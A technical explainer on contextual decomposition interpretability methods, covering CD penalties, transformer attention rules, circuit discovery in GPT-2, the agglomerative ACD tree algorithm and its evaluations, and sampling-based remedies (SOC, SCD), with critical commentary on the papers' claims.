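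Earlier methods penalised explanations based on gradients, which requires gradients of gradients and more than doubles the memory needed. CD scores are computed in the forward pass, so ordinary training code can handle them. If the early layers stay fixed, the method doesn't need gradients for those layers.

The main experiment used a public skin cancer dataset in which about half of the benign images, and none of the malignant ones, contain coloured patches. A network can therefore learn to treat a patch as a sign that an image is benign. Rieger and colleagues located the patches automatically by their colour and trained an image network with a target score of zero for them. The table gives averages over three runs. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, and F1 combines the share of cancers it finds with the share of its cancer predictions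 that are correct.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CD penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The CD penalty did best, but it beat leaving out the patched images by only 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1. The gradient penalty may have done poorly partly because memory limits restricted it to small batches and few settings.

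A toy experiment showed a larger effect. In the training images, each handwritten digit had its own colour, and in the test images the colours were inverted. An ordinarily trained network classified only 0.2% of the test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned the colours. A single pixel carries colour but no shape, so Rieger and colleagues penalised the CD scores of single pixels but not those of groups, which left the network free to use interactions between pixels. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, compared with 0.2% and 10.0% for two gradient-based penalties. On an easier task, where a grey patch in a corner revealed the digit, all three penalties gave at least 97% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for ordinary training.

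They also trained LSTMs on SST after planting misleading cues in the training sentences, then tested them on sentences without the planted cues:

| Planted cue (positive / negative reviews) | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CD penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "text" / "video" | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| one of "the" and "a" for each class | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| one of "he" and "she" for each class | 64.2% | 78.0% |

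The last row covers only test sentences that contain one of the pronouns.

These results are more direct evidence that CD scores are faithful than agreement with human labels is, because the penalty changes the network and the test measures its behaviour. If the score for "text" had nothing to do with how the LSTM used the word, pushing the score to zero shouldn't have made the LSTM rely on it less. But the penalty didn't fully restore accuracy, since Singh and colleagues reached 86.2% with an LSTM trained on unaltered SST using the same public code. One possible reason for the gap is that the penalty acts only on the phrase part. CD counts a planted word's interactions with other words as context, so the network can still use the word through them.

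The user can also set a nonzero target for a feature's importance. On a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, Rieger and colleagues pushed the network to give race more importance, on the grounds that other features relate to reoffending differently in different groups. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share the network would have recommended for jail fell from 47% to 39% for black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants. Removing race from the network's inputs instead gave 44% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The method doesn't help decide whether such a use of race is acceptable, because the user supplies the targets.

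### Attention

CD needs a rule for each layer, and *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) objected early on that this might make it difficult or impossible to use on networks with attention. Singh and colleagues likewise write in the notes to their published code that CD often works unmodified on common image networks but that custom layers may need their own function.

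Attention is the central component of transformers. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position in the text. It compares one position's query with the keys of all available positions, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The head's output for that position is the weighted average of the values.

Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, left the weights alone and split only the values. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the phrase part of the output is

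$$\beta_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, \beta^v_j$$

This method treats attention weights the way LRP-all treats LSTM gates, so a word gets credit for the values it supplies but none for redirecting attention to other words. For ReLUs, the method uses the Shapley average again.

The final version of the same work, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, splits the weights too:

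$$\beta_{\text{weights}} = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{\beta_{\text{key}}^\top \beta_{\text{query}}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big), \qquad \beta_{\text{output}} = \beta_{\text{weights}}\, \beta_{\text{value}}$$

The number $d_k$ is the length of a key. At every step the context gets the remainder, as in the newer ReLU rule. Queries, keys and values come from linear layers, so they follow the proportional bias rule.

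The two versions can split the same output very differently. Suppose the phrase is a single word and the first attention layer is processing a word outside it, with weight 0.1 on the phrase and 0.9 on another word outside it. If the values are 4 and 1, the output is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. The first version gives the phrase 0.4 and the context 0.9. In the final version, the phrase part of the query is zero because the query comes from outside the phrase. Both attention scores are then zero, so the softmax gives each word a weight of 0.5. The phrase gets 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the context gets the remainder, −0.7. The earlier forgetting example shows the same effect. The final paper does not compare the two rules.

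Layer normalisation, which transformers apply many times, is also nonlinear. It subtracts the mean of a position's activations and divides by their standard deviation. The final paper gives no rule for it, and describes self-attention as the only module that earlier work had not covered. Centring each part separately and dividing both by the standard deviation of the total keeps the parts summing to the normalised total, but the context then affects the phrase's scale. For example, a phrase part of (2, 0) becomes (1, −1) when the context part is (0, 4), but (0.33, −0.33) when the context part is (0, 8). Anyone reproducing the scores would need to know which rule the program applies.

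The evidence on phrases comes from the first version, which applied CD to BERT, a transformer that reads the whole text at once. The top-scoring phrases from film reviews, such as "a beautiful madness" and "the movie fails", matched their sentiment. Eleven graduate students also compared explanations of an accurate model and a deliberately damaged one. They picked out the accurate model more often with CD than with LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that left them at about chance level. Integrated gradients did about as well as CD on film reviews and better on news topics. Hsu and colleagues did not repeat the negation test, so these results give little evidence about interactions in BERT. Occlusion with sampled replacement words, another way to score phrases on BERT, does not use layer rules.

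### From phrases to attention heads

The final version instead uses CD to find a circuit, a small set of components responsible for a particular behaviour. It puts an attention head in focus, rather than a phrase, and measures how much that head contributes to other parts of the network. For example, GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", and researchers had already worked out by hand which heads are involved.

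The phrase part of a head's output is now its deviation from the head's average output over altered sentences, here with random names. The average itself is the context part. CD carries both forward to a set of target components $T$, and the score of a source head $s$ is

$$R(s, T) = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{\lVert \beta_t \rVert_1}{\lVert \gamma_t \rVert_1}$$

When the target is the network's output, the score is usually the task's measure computed from the phrase part, such as the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". The algorithm starts at the output, selects the heads with the highest scores, removes those the circuit doesn't need, and makes the selected heads the next targets. It stops when the circuit performs about as well as the whole network or no longer improves.

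GPT-2 also has heads that work against the correct answer. The score in the formula helps find them because it ignores signs, but the score alone doesn't show whether a head helps or hurts.

Hsu and colleagues describe their equations as free of approximations, but they mention in an appendix a correction for numerical instability. When the two parts have opposite signs, the program may set one to zero and give the other the total. This would turn 3 and −3 in the ReLU example into 0 and 0. The sum stays exact, but the correction discards the opposition between phrase and context that CD was designed to record. That may be harmless when ranking heads, but it would be a serious problem when explaining "not good".

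The method was tested on three tasks. Two used the smallest GPT-2: the task with names, and a task in which the year a period ends must be later than the year it begins. The third used a four-layer network that completes the documentation of Python functions. Compared with the circuits found by hand, the method's circuits had an average AUC of 97%. The search took seconds, while ACDC, an older method that alters activations and reruns the network, took hours. EAP, which approximates such reruns with gradients, was about as fast as the new method but slightly less accurate on two of the tasks.

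A circuit should also work when everything outside it is disabled. Faithfulness measures this. It is 1 if the circuit performs as well as the full network and 0 if it performs no better than a network with all heads disabled. CD's circuits reached 1 with fewer heads than EAP's on all three tasks. The abstract's claim that CD's circuits beat "the baselines" here was not tested against ACDC, which was too slow to include. The circuits found by hand did better than CD's circuits of the same size.

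The abstract also describes the circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones. The underlying test measures how often a CD circuit is more faithful than a random one, so the figure means that the CD circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of the random circuits. Many of the random circuits were much larger, up to about 60% of the full network for the two GPT-2 tasks. The CD circuit for the names task contained only 0.4% of the network's nodes, counting each head separately at each position.

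These experiments disable parts of the network and measure what happens, so they test CD's scores against the network's behaviour. Average performance can still hide failures. On the Python task, the CD circuit scored 3.235 on the task's measure, not far below the full network's 3.661, but it named the correct variable in only 57% of cases, while the full network got them all right.

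## How agglomerative contextual decomposition builds a tree

CD can score every phrase in a review, but this can produce more than a thousand scores, many of them for fragments like "of the". In his dissertation, Murdoch explains that a further method is needed because interactions soon become too numerous to inspect by hand, so a program has to choose a few informative ones.

Singh and colleagues introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) in the same paper as the contextual decomposition (CD) rules for image networks. ACD starts from single words, grows some of them into longer phrases, and displays the result as a tree with a CD score for each phrase. The name comes from agglomerative clustering, a standard technique that puts every item in its own group and then merges groups step by step. ACD chooses merges by how much they change the CD score, rather than by how similar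 the items are, as ordinary clustering does.

### The algorithm

For a sentence, ACD goes through these steps:

1. Compute the CD score of every single word and put the words in a queue, ranked by score.
2. Take the top-ranked groups out of the queue and add them to the tree. A parameter $k$ sets how many. Singh and colleagues used 90 for text and 95 for images.
3. For each group just added, form up to two candidates: the same phrase plus the next word on its left, and the same phrase plus the next word on its right.
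4. Rank each candidate by its marginal gain and put it in the queue.
5. Go back to step 2 until the tree includes every word.

The marginal gain of adding a word $w$ to a group $A$ is the score of the enlarged group minus the score of the group before enlargement:

$$m(A, w) = s(A \text{ and } w) - s(A)$$

Singh's dissertation, *Useful interpretability for real-world machine learning* (2022), gives the algorithm with exactly this priority. The priority does not use an absolute value, so a candidate that lowers the score ranks below one that leaves it unchanged. Single words enter the queue with their plain CD scores, which fits the same formula because an empty phrase has a CD score of zero.

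Growing phrases this way takes far fewer passes through the network than scoring every phrase. A tree over $T$ words has at most $2T - 1$ groups, counting the single words and the whole sentence, and each group yields at most two candidates. Adding the $T$ single words gives at most $5T - 2$ scores. The longest SST review, with 52 words, needs at most 258 passes instead of 1,378, and a Yelp review of average length needs at most 798 instead of 12,880.

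These steps don't depend on CD. Singh and colleagues point out that the procedure works for any predictive model, as long as there is some way to score a group of inputs. Their published code lets users replace CD with occlusion or with a method called build-up, which keeps only the group and sets everything else to a reference value. Later researchers kept the growing procedure but replaced the scores with sampled ones.

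The code is available as a Python package called acd. According to its readme, the project is actively maintained, but in 2026 its entry in the Ecosyste.ms index of open-source software, *Hierarchical neural-net interpretations (ACD)*, showed no changes for more than four years.

### How many groups at once

Step 2 poses a problem for anyone reimplementing ACD, because the paper says only that the algorithm selects all groups "within k% of the highest-scoring group". Suppose the queue holds scores of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.2, and $k$ is 90. Taken literally, "within 90%" includes anything above a tenth of the top score, so both 0.8 and 0.1 are selected. If the phrase means "at least 90% of the top score", only 0.8 is selected. Neither reading works once the best remaining score is negative. Ninety per cent of −0.2 is −0.18, which is higher than −0.2, so the algorithm would select nothing and never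 finish.

The program instead selects every group at or above a given percentile of the current scores, according to the copy of Singh's helper functions in INK Lab's repository. With $k = 90$ and no ties, it selects one group at a time while the queue has ten entries or fewer, and two while it has 11 to 20. In a 52-word review, the first round selects six words, so six phrases can start growing in different places. The function that sets the threshold can also rank by absolute value, an option the paper does not mention.

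The listing also has no step for merging two phrases, although the paper's examples include such mergers. The helper functions treat a phrase as an unbroken block of words and allow each word to belong to only one block at a time. Presumably two phrases merge when one of them grows enough to close the gap between them. When a block covers several earlier blocks, the program draws it one row above the highest of them. A phrase's height in the picture therefore shows how many layers of phrases lie beneath it, but is a poor guide to when ACD selected it.

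### Growing "not very good"

Singh and colleagues introduce ACD with the phrase "not very good", which they use as a toy example without numbers. Suppose CD gives these scores for the positive class:

| Phrase | CD score |
|---|---|
| not | −0.2 |
| very | 0.1 |
| good | 0.8 |
| not very | −0.1 |
| very good | 1.3 |
| not very good | −0.9 |

ACD selects "good" first. Its only neighbour is "very", so the only candidate phrase is "very good", with a marginal gain of 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5. This is higher than for either remaining single word, so ACD adds "very good" to the tree. The next candidate is "not very good", with a marginal gain of −0.9 − 1.3 = −2.2. It ranks last, but "not" is the only word left, so the phrase still completes the tree. From the bottom up, the tree shows that "good" is positive, "very" strengthens it, and "not" makes the whole phrase negative.

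After selecting "very good", a program that followed the listing exactly would still have "very" in the queue at 0.1, ahead of "not". It would select "very" and then propose "not very", which overlaps with "very good". A tree can't contain both, so an implementation has to discard words and phrases that it has already merged into larger ones. The helper functions prevent the overlap by assigning each word to a single block.

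### Marginal gain and interaction

Singh and colleagues call the quantity in step 4 the "CD interaction score". That is not how Murdoch and colleagues used the idea in 2018, when they tested negation by subtracting the scores of both parts. ACD subtracts only one. The two quantities differ by the added word's own score:

$$m(A, w) = I(A, w) + s(w)$$

| Step | Marginal gain | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|
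| "very" joins "good" | 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5 | 1.3 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "not" joins "very good" | −0.9 − 1.3 = −2.2 | −0.9 − 1.3 + 0.2 = −2.0 |
| "not" joins "very" | −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2 | −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0 |
| "very" joins "not" | −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1 | −0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0 |

For "not" and "very good", the marginal gain (−2.2) is close to the interaction score (−2.0) because "not" has little sentiment of its own. With a stronger word, the difference can account for the entire gain. If "terrible" scores −1.5 and joins a neutral "film" without any interaction, the marginal gain is −1.5 and the interaction score is zero. Mistaking that gain for an interaction would suggest that the network treats "terrible film" as a special combination, when it has only added the two words' scores.

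The last two rows also show that the interaction score of "not" and "very" is the same whichever word the phrase grows from, but the marginal gain is −0.2 starting from "very" and 0.1 starting from "not".

Marginal gain is a defensible criterion for deciding what to merge next. It measures how much the displayed score will change, and a tree that skipped large changes would be misleading. But the tree displays only phrase scores, so a reader has to work out the interactions by subtraction.

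### One sentence, two trees

The ranking uses signed scores, so the tree depends on which class is scored. Suppose the scores for the negative class are the ones above with the signs reversed. "Not" is then the highest-scoring word, at 0.2. The candidate "not very" has a marginal gain of −0.1, equal to the score of "very" and well above that of "good", at −0.8. Adding "good" to "not very" then gives a gain of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

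| Selection | Ranked by positive class | Ranked by negative class |
|---|---|---|
| First | good | not |
| Second | very good | not very |
| Third | not very good | not very good |

The two trees come from the same network and sentence, and their scores differ only in sign, but "very good" doesn't appear in the second tree. The first tree shows "very good" being negated. In the second, "not very" becomes strongly negative when "good" is added, which is arithmetically correct but confusing as an explanation.

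With two classes, a program can use the difference between the class scores, but the sign depends on which score is subtracted. INK Lab's wrapper for CD subtracts the second class's score from the first's, and its SST reader puts the positive class first, so the result is the positive score minus the negative score.

In longer sentences, signed ranking can make ACD add neutral words to a phrase before it adds a negation. Suppose the example becomes "not very good tonight", where "tonight" scores zero and interacts with nothing. After "very good", adding "tonight" has a marginal gain of 0, while adding "not" has a marginal gain of −2.2. ACD therefore forms "very good tonight" first, and "not very good" never appears. In a long review, the phrase could take in many neutral words before the negation next to it, even though a strong negation is an interaction that readers would want the tree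 to show early.

Ranking by absolute value fixes this example, since 2.2 is then the largest value in the queue and "not very good" comes right after "very good". Singh and colleagues publish trees with long negative phrases as well as positive ones, which would be easier to obtain with this ranking, but they don't say whether they used it.

### What growth by adjacent words can miss

ACD only scores contiguous phrases. In "not particularly good", CD can score "not" and "good" together without "particularly", but ACD has to include it, so its score mixes the effect of the negation with the effect of "particularly". One extra word may not matter much. But in constructions like "neither… nor", or when a "but" changes the meaning of something ten words earlier, ACD can only score the two parts together with every word between them.

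ACD can also miss phrases whose words are adjacent, because it grows phrases in small steps. Suppose "must" and "see" both score zero and "must see" scores 1.5, in a review that ends with "a must see for fans". ACD finds the pair if it selects either word and then tries adding the other. But if it first extends "for fans" to include "see", and then adds "must", the tree will contain "must see for fans" but not "must see". The reader will see the score jump when "must" is added, but won't be able to tell that the jump comes from "must" and "see" together. Greedy algorithms generally have this weakness, because they take the best next step and don't revise earlier ones. ACD is most likely to miss idioms made of neutral words, because it starts from high-scoring words.

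ACD also grows phrases from adjacent words without regard to grammar. An example in the appendix of Singh and colleagues is a review that dismisses a film as an unessential sequel to Disney's *Peter Pan*. ACD picked out "unessential sequel to", "classic disney adaptation" and "peter pan", then extended the second of these to "classic disney adaptation of". Phrases that end in a preposition look untidy, but an LSTM doesn't have to follow a parser's phrases, and forcing the tree to follow them could hide what the network does. Other methods build the tree from the top down by splitting the sentence.

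Some relevant groups of words are not phrases. Singh's dissertation describes a separate technique, transformation importance (TRIM), which rewrites the input in other terms and scores those terms. In one experiment, he applied it with CD to a network that classifies news articles as real or fake with 94.8% accuracy. He replaced the words with topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles. The topic that contributed most to "fake" on average included "clinton" and "emails", which can appear anywhere in the text. This network ignores word order, so TRIM can't show how negation affects its predictions. TRIM also doesn't produce a tree.

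### A review with two well-read halves

The paper's main text example is a negative review that the SST model, an LSTM, classified as positive. The review says that a great ensemble cast can't lift a heartfelt film out of the ordinary. ACD's tree gives a positive score to "a great ensemble cast" and a negative score to "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". (The program that splits text into words separates "n't" from "can't".) Both scores are right, but the combined phrase wrongly gets a positive score.

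The tree is more useful than a row of coloured words because it narrows the error down to one step and shows that the LSTM handled the negation inside the second half. A list of word scores would probably have shown "great" and "heartfelt" as positive, and a reader might have wrongly guessed that the network had ignored "n't".

Singh and colleagues go further and suggest that the LSTM has learned a mistaken positive interaction between the halves, but the colours of the tree don't establish that. If the first half scored +2 and the second −1, a network that only added them would reach +1 and make the same mistake. The error would then come from the sizes of the two scores, not from an interaction. Subtracting the sum of the halves' scores from the whole sentence's score would show whether there was an interaction, but the paper gives the scores for this sentence only as colours.

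Singh and colleagues also ran ACD on every sentence in the SST validation set and collected the phrases with the highest and lowest scores, averaging over all the trees in which a phrase occurred. Some examples, with the full stop counted as a word:

| Length | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pleasurable, glorious | grotesque, sleep |
| 3 | great fun . | conspicuously lacks . |
| 5 | a pretty amazing accomplishment . | ultimately a pointless endeavor . |
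| 8 | presents it with an unforgettable visual panache . | my reaction in a word : disappointment . |

Singh and colleagues note that all of the phrases have the right sentiment, but this is a mild test. The phrases come from the two extremes of a fairly accurate classifier, and nearly all of them contain a word that indicates the sentiment by itself. Adding up word scores might have produced a similar list.

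### Skates and a puck

ACD grows patches in photographs by adding neighbouring pixels. Singh and colleagues applied it to VGG-16, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet. To save computation, they began with coarse blocks of pixels and filled in any pixels that a patch had surrounded. After a fixed number of rounds, the program stopped growing patches and merged the remaining ones one at a time.

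In a picture of a hockey player, the network correctly predicted "puck". ACD found one patch on the puck and another on the player's skates, both of which supported that class. "Puck" came out clearly ahead of the other leading classes only when the two patches were merged. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to use skates as evidence for a puck, which they describe as dataset bias. Relying on skates makes sense in a collection where pucks usually appear in hockey pictures, but it could cause errors elsewhere.

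This hypothesis about the network is specific and easy to check by photographing a puck on a table, or painting over the skates, and seeing whether the prediction changes. The paper doesn't report such a check. The result could also be explained without an interaction, because two weak pieces of evidence can add up to put a class ahead.

### Eleven students

Examples like these depend on who selects them. Murdoch calls validation a recurring challenge in his work because every new method required a new way to evaluate it. To evaluate ACD, the researchers surveyed eleven graduate students at their own university, who had all taken a machine learning class.

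The first part had right and wrong answers. Singh and colleagues damaged each of their three networks by shuffling some of its weights at random:

| Dataset | Weights shuffled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 25% | 85.8% | 79.8% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 25% | 97.7% | 79.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.8% | 42.8% | 32.3% |

The students saw explanations of two predictions from each version and had to decide which version was more accurate. Only the good network had classified one of the two examples correctly, and only the damaged network had classified the other correctly, so the students could not decide by counting correct answers. Each student answered 36 questions, three for each combination of dataset and method. The four methods were ACD, CD without a tree, integrated gradients and occlusion.

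On SST, students did better than chance only with ACD and CD. The gaps between ACD and the two older methods were statistically significant, but the gap between ACD and CD was not. On MNIST, all the methods performed about equally. On ImageNet, students did better than chance only with ACD, though its lead over the other methods was not significant, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15.

The comparison with CD matters most here, because the word scores at the bottom of an ACD tree are CD scores. If CD alone does about as well, the survey gives no good evidence that the tree helps people judge a text classifier. The survey is still evidence that the scores reflect how the network works, because students could hardly have recognised the damaged network otherwise.

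The sample was too small to detect a moderate benefit from the tree. Eleven students answered three questions each, which gives 33 answers for each method and dataset. Random guessing would get between 11 and 22 of them right (33% to 67%) about 95% of the time. The answers are also not independent, since each student contributed three and everyone saw the same examples. All four methods used the same three pairs, which keeps the comparison fair, but the SST result therefore rests on six sentences of five to twenty words. The methods might have ranked differently on other sentences. Singh's 2022 dissertation reports the same survey with no additional participants.

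### Ranking trust

In the second part, the students ranked four explanations of each prediction by how much each made them trust the model, for three predictions per dataset. ACD came first by a wide margin on ImageNet, with an average rank of 3.5 out of 4. (The questionnaire used 1 for the most trustworthy, but higher numbers are better in the published chart, so the scale must have been reversed in between.) Its lead over every other method was significant on ImageNet and SST, with p-values below 0.005. On MNIST, only its lead over occlusion was significant.

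Since CD was among the other methods, the students preferred the tree to the same scores without one, for text as well as photographs. The paper's commentary is hard to reconcile with this. It says that the hierarchy was beneficial only on ImageNet, but the next sentence reports the significant result for SST.

This kind of preference shows which display people like, but it is weak evidence about the network. Readers are likely to trust an explanation that groups words as they would, whether or not the network groups them that way, and a picture with more rows may just look more thorough. The students could also tell the methods apart because only some displays contained groups, and students at the same university as a method's inventors may guess which display is the new one.

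The survey also used only correct predictions by the undamaged network, where trust is appropriate, so a method that made every prediction look reasonable could have ranked first. A good explanation should also lower trust when the model is wrong. The misclassified review suggests that ACD's trees can expose an error, but the students did not rank trust in a case like that.

### Trees under attack

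The last experiment tested whether ACD's trees are stable. An adversarial attack changes an image slightly to make a network misclassify it, though a person would still see the same thing. Singh and colleagues attacked the MNIST network with five standard methods and built trees for the images before and after the attacks. In one case, the network misclassified an attacked image of a handwritten 0 as a 6, but the tree explaining the class "0" stayed much the same.

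To measure this, they ranked the pixels of each image by the order in which ACD had added them to the tree, then computed the correlation between the ranks before and after the attack. A tree explains one class at a time, so they averaged the results for the original class and the new one. For comparison, they ran the same growing procedure with occlusion scores. The table gives averages over 100 predictions per attack:

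| Attack | ACD with CD scores | Same procedure with occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.762 | 0.259 |
| DeepFool | 0.694 | 0.202 |
| Boundary | 0.684 | 0.155 |
| Gradient | 0.662 | 0.196 |
| FGSM | 0.590 | 0.131 |

The difference is large for every attack. Both columns use the same growing procedure, so the difference must come from the scores. This is a good reason to prefer CD to occlusion for building trees of digits if one wants explanations that stay stable under small amounts of noise.

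Singh and colleagues also take the result as evidence that ACD captures fundamental features of an image and ignores spurious noise. But the noise changed the network's prediction, so a faithful explanation of the new prediction should reflect whatever caused the change. That difference may well be in the scores, which the rank correlation leaves out. If the scores also barely changed, the stable tree would suggest that the method had missed something.

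A method can also easily be stable without revealing anything about the network. One that always started in the middle of the image and worked outwards would get a correlation of 1 on this test. MNIST digits sit in the centre of a blank background, so even the trees of two unrelated digits may resemble each other somewhat. The paper doesn't report the correlation between such trees, which makes it difficult to judge how much of the 0.59 to 0.76 is specific to the image. Another check would be to scramble the network's weights and see whether the trees change, as they should.

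There is no comparable test for text. Replacing a word with a synonym would be the obvious counterpart to a small change in an image, and would test the trees on the kind of input CD was made for.

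## Why a phrase's score still depends on its context, and the sampling remedy

The scores in an ACD tree depend partly on the words around each phrase, although they should show what the phrase contributes on its own. Jin, Du and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that both CD and ACD's version of it use the rest of the sentence to calculate the phrase part. The same phrase can therefore get different scores in different sentences. They proposed two algorithms that replace the surrounding words with many sampled alternatives and average the results.

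### The case against CD and ACD

The interaction score for Ann and Bob was 50 − 10 − 20 = 20, where 50 is what they earn together and 10 and 20 are what each earns alone. If we instead subtract what each adds when the other is already there, the score is 50 − 30 − 40 = −20.

Jin and colleagues state the same point in terms of game theory. If $v(S)$ is the value of a group of words $S$, the marginal interaction between phrases $A$ and $B$ is

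$$I_S(A,B) = [v(S \cup A \cup B) - v(S)] - [v(S \cup A) - v(S)] - [v(S \cup B) - v(S)]$$

This has the same form as the interaction score, with a bracket in place of each phrase's score. The brackets for $A$ and $B$ each leave out the other phrase. So an interaction score measures a marginal interaction only if each part's score stays the same when the other part changes.

CD's scores don't meet this condition. When $A$ is in focus, $B$ belongs to the context part γ, and half of each activation share comes from adding the phrase to γ. ACD's rule for ReLUs leaves γ out, but ACD also splits the bias proportionally, so γ still affects the phrase part. In the earlier example, a larger context part lowered the phrase part from 2.2 to 2.1.

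The argument so far requires only that the two parts not affect each other's scores. Jin and colleagues also set $S$ to the empty set, which requires that a phrase's score not depend on any other word in the sentence, a property called context independence. This requirement suits a tree that grows from single words, but it is an additional choice that doesn't follow from the definition of an interaction.

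### How much context gets in

The equations show that CD's scores depend on context, but the dependence need not be large. In the one-unit "not good" example, the phrase part of "good" is 0.526 next to "not" and would be 0.557 if the influence of "not" were set to zero. The interaction score would then change from −0.321 to 0.205 − 0.557 = −0.352, so CD understates the negation by about 9%.

A stronger negation changes the score of "good" a little more. If the previous word contributed −4 to the gate instead of −2, "good" would get 0.480, and however negative that input became, the score would never fall below 0.469. Context affects only half of the average, which limits the error in a single gate. A full LSTM repeats the calculation at every word and in every unit, so the errors may add up to more than in this example.

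The LSTM version of CD doesn't divide the output gate, so other words can also change a phrase's score through that gate, which Jin and colleagues don't discuss. In the earlier forgetting example, an output gate of 0.5 reduced the phrase part to 0.479. If other words had set the gate to 0.9, the phrase part would have been 0.862. This is a deduction from the equations, not an experimental result, but the change is much larger than the one in the "not good" example.

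At the last word, all phrases in a sentence pass through the same output gate. The gate therefore rescales their scores together, entry by entry, and does not create an interaction by itself. It is mainly a problem for comparing a phrase's scores across reviews.

### N-context independent importance

To remove the dependence, Jin and colleagues define a phrase's importance as the change in output when they mask the phrase, averaged over many possible contexts. The number $N$ sets how many words on each side of the phrase may vary:

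$$\phi_N(p, x) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\big[s(x_{-\delta};\, \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta} \setminus p;\, \hat{x}_\delta)\big]$$

Here $x_{-\delta}$ is the sentence without the $N$ words on either side of the phrase $p$, $\hat{x}_\delta$ is a random replacement for those words, and $s$ is the logit. The notation $\setminus p$ means the phrase is masked. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting" with $N = 1$, one would replace "is" and "interesting" with other words that fit and record how much masking "very" changes the logit each time.

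If $N$ covers the whole sentence, the formula becomes

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus p) \mid p \subseteq x\big]$$

A phrase's context-independent score is the average effect of masking the phrase across all sentences that contain it. Most long phrases occur in the training texts only once or not at all, too rarely to give a reliable average. Jin and colleagues therefore train a language model on those texts and sample the contexts from it.

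Averaging over sampled contexts stops the score from depending on one particular sentence, but it still depends on the kinds of sentence in which the phrase usually appears. In the invented "not interesting" model, "interesting" alone adds 2 to the positive logit, while adding it after "not" lowers the logit by 1.5. If one sampled context in ten contains "not" and the others are neutral, the score is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.65, rather than the 2 that the word adds in isolation.

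### One sentence or all sentences

The left-hand side of the second formula does not include the sentence $x$, so a phrase gets the same score in every review. This score is a global explanation, which describes the model in general, but people usually use CD to explain a single prediction.

The difference matters for words whose meaning depends on the subject. Suppose a classifier treats "unpredictable" as praise for a plot (+1) and as criticism of a car's steering (−1), and 80% of the sampled contexts are about plots and the rest are about steering. The context-independent score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, even in a review that complains about the steering. A reader who looked only at the word's score would conclude the model had mistaken the complaint for praise.

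In a tree, the next row up corrects the mistake. "Steering is unpredictable" gets a negative score, and the drop appears as an interaction between "steering" and "unpredictable". The best argument for context independence is that every influence of one phrase on another then appears where the two join. If the score of "good" already included some of the effect of "not", the change in score at "not good" would be too small.

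The weaker requirement seems better for explaining one prediction, though. The scores of an interaction's two parts must not depend on each other, but there is no general reason to average over the rest of the review. Jin and colleagues allow for this in an appendix, where they keep chosen words fixed while sampling the others. With "not" fixed in "not very interesting", both "interesting" and "very interesting" get negative scores, because removing either one makes the sentence less negative. The interaction between "very" and "interesting" is positive.

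Their experiments use $N = 10$, which is close to full context independence for short reviews. In a sentence of up to 11 words, sampling replaces every word outside the phrase. In a long sentence, the method can fail to meet even the weaker requirement. If a tree joins two halves of 26 words each, sampling for the first half replaces only the nearest 10 words of the second, so the other 16 can still affect the first half's score.

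### Sampling and Occlusion

Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) applies the formula directly to the model's output:

1. Remove up to $N$ words on each side of the phrase and sample replacements from the language model. Do this $K$ times.
2. Run the classifier on each new sentence.
3. Replace the phrase with padding tokens, which stand for empty positions, and run the classifier again.
4. Subtract the second logit from the first and average the $K$ differences.

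Ordinary occlusion is the same procedure without the first step. SOC does not require access to the network's internals, so it works on any text classifier.

Suppose SOC draws ten contexts for each word of "not interesting", and in each case nine are neutral and one contains the other word. The score for "interesting" is then the 1.65 calculated above, and the score for "not" is 0.9 × (−0.5) − 0.1 × 4 = −0.85.

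| Method | "not" | "interesting" | "not interesting" | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | −0.5 | +2 | −2 | −3.5 |
| Occlusion | −4 | −1.5 | −2 | +3.5 |
| SOC | −0.85 | +1.65 | −2 | −2.8 |

Unlike occlusion, SOC gets the signs right, but the scores of the single words still include a fifth of the interaction. That share would be larger if the language model often followed "not" with words of praise, as a model trained on reviews might.

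### Sampling and Contextual Decomposition

Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD) keeps CD's passage through the network and changes how it divides activation functions. It also starts with $K$ sampled contexts. The classifier reads each new sentence, and the program records the total input $h$ to every sigmoid, tanh or other activation function. SCD then carries the phrase part β through the network and computes its share at each of these functions from the recorded inputs:

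$$\beta' = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\sigma(h_k) - \sigma(h_k - \beta)\big]$$

Each term is the change in the function's output when the phrase's input is removed from one of the sampled sentences. The context part of the original sentence is no longer used to calculate the phrase's share.

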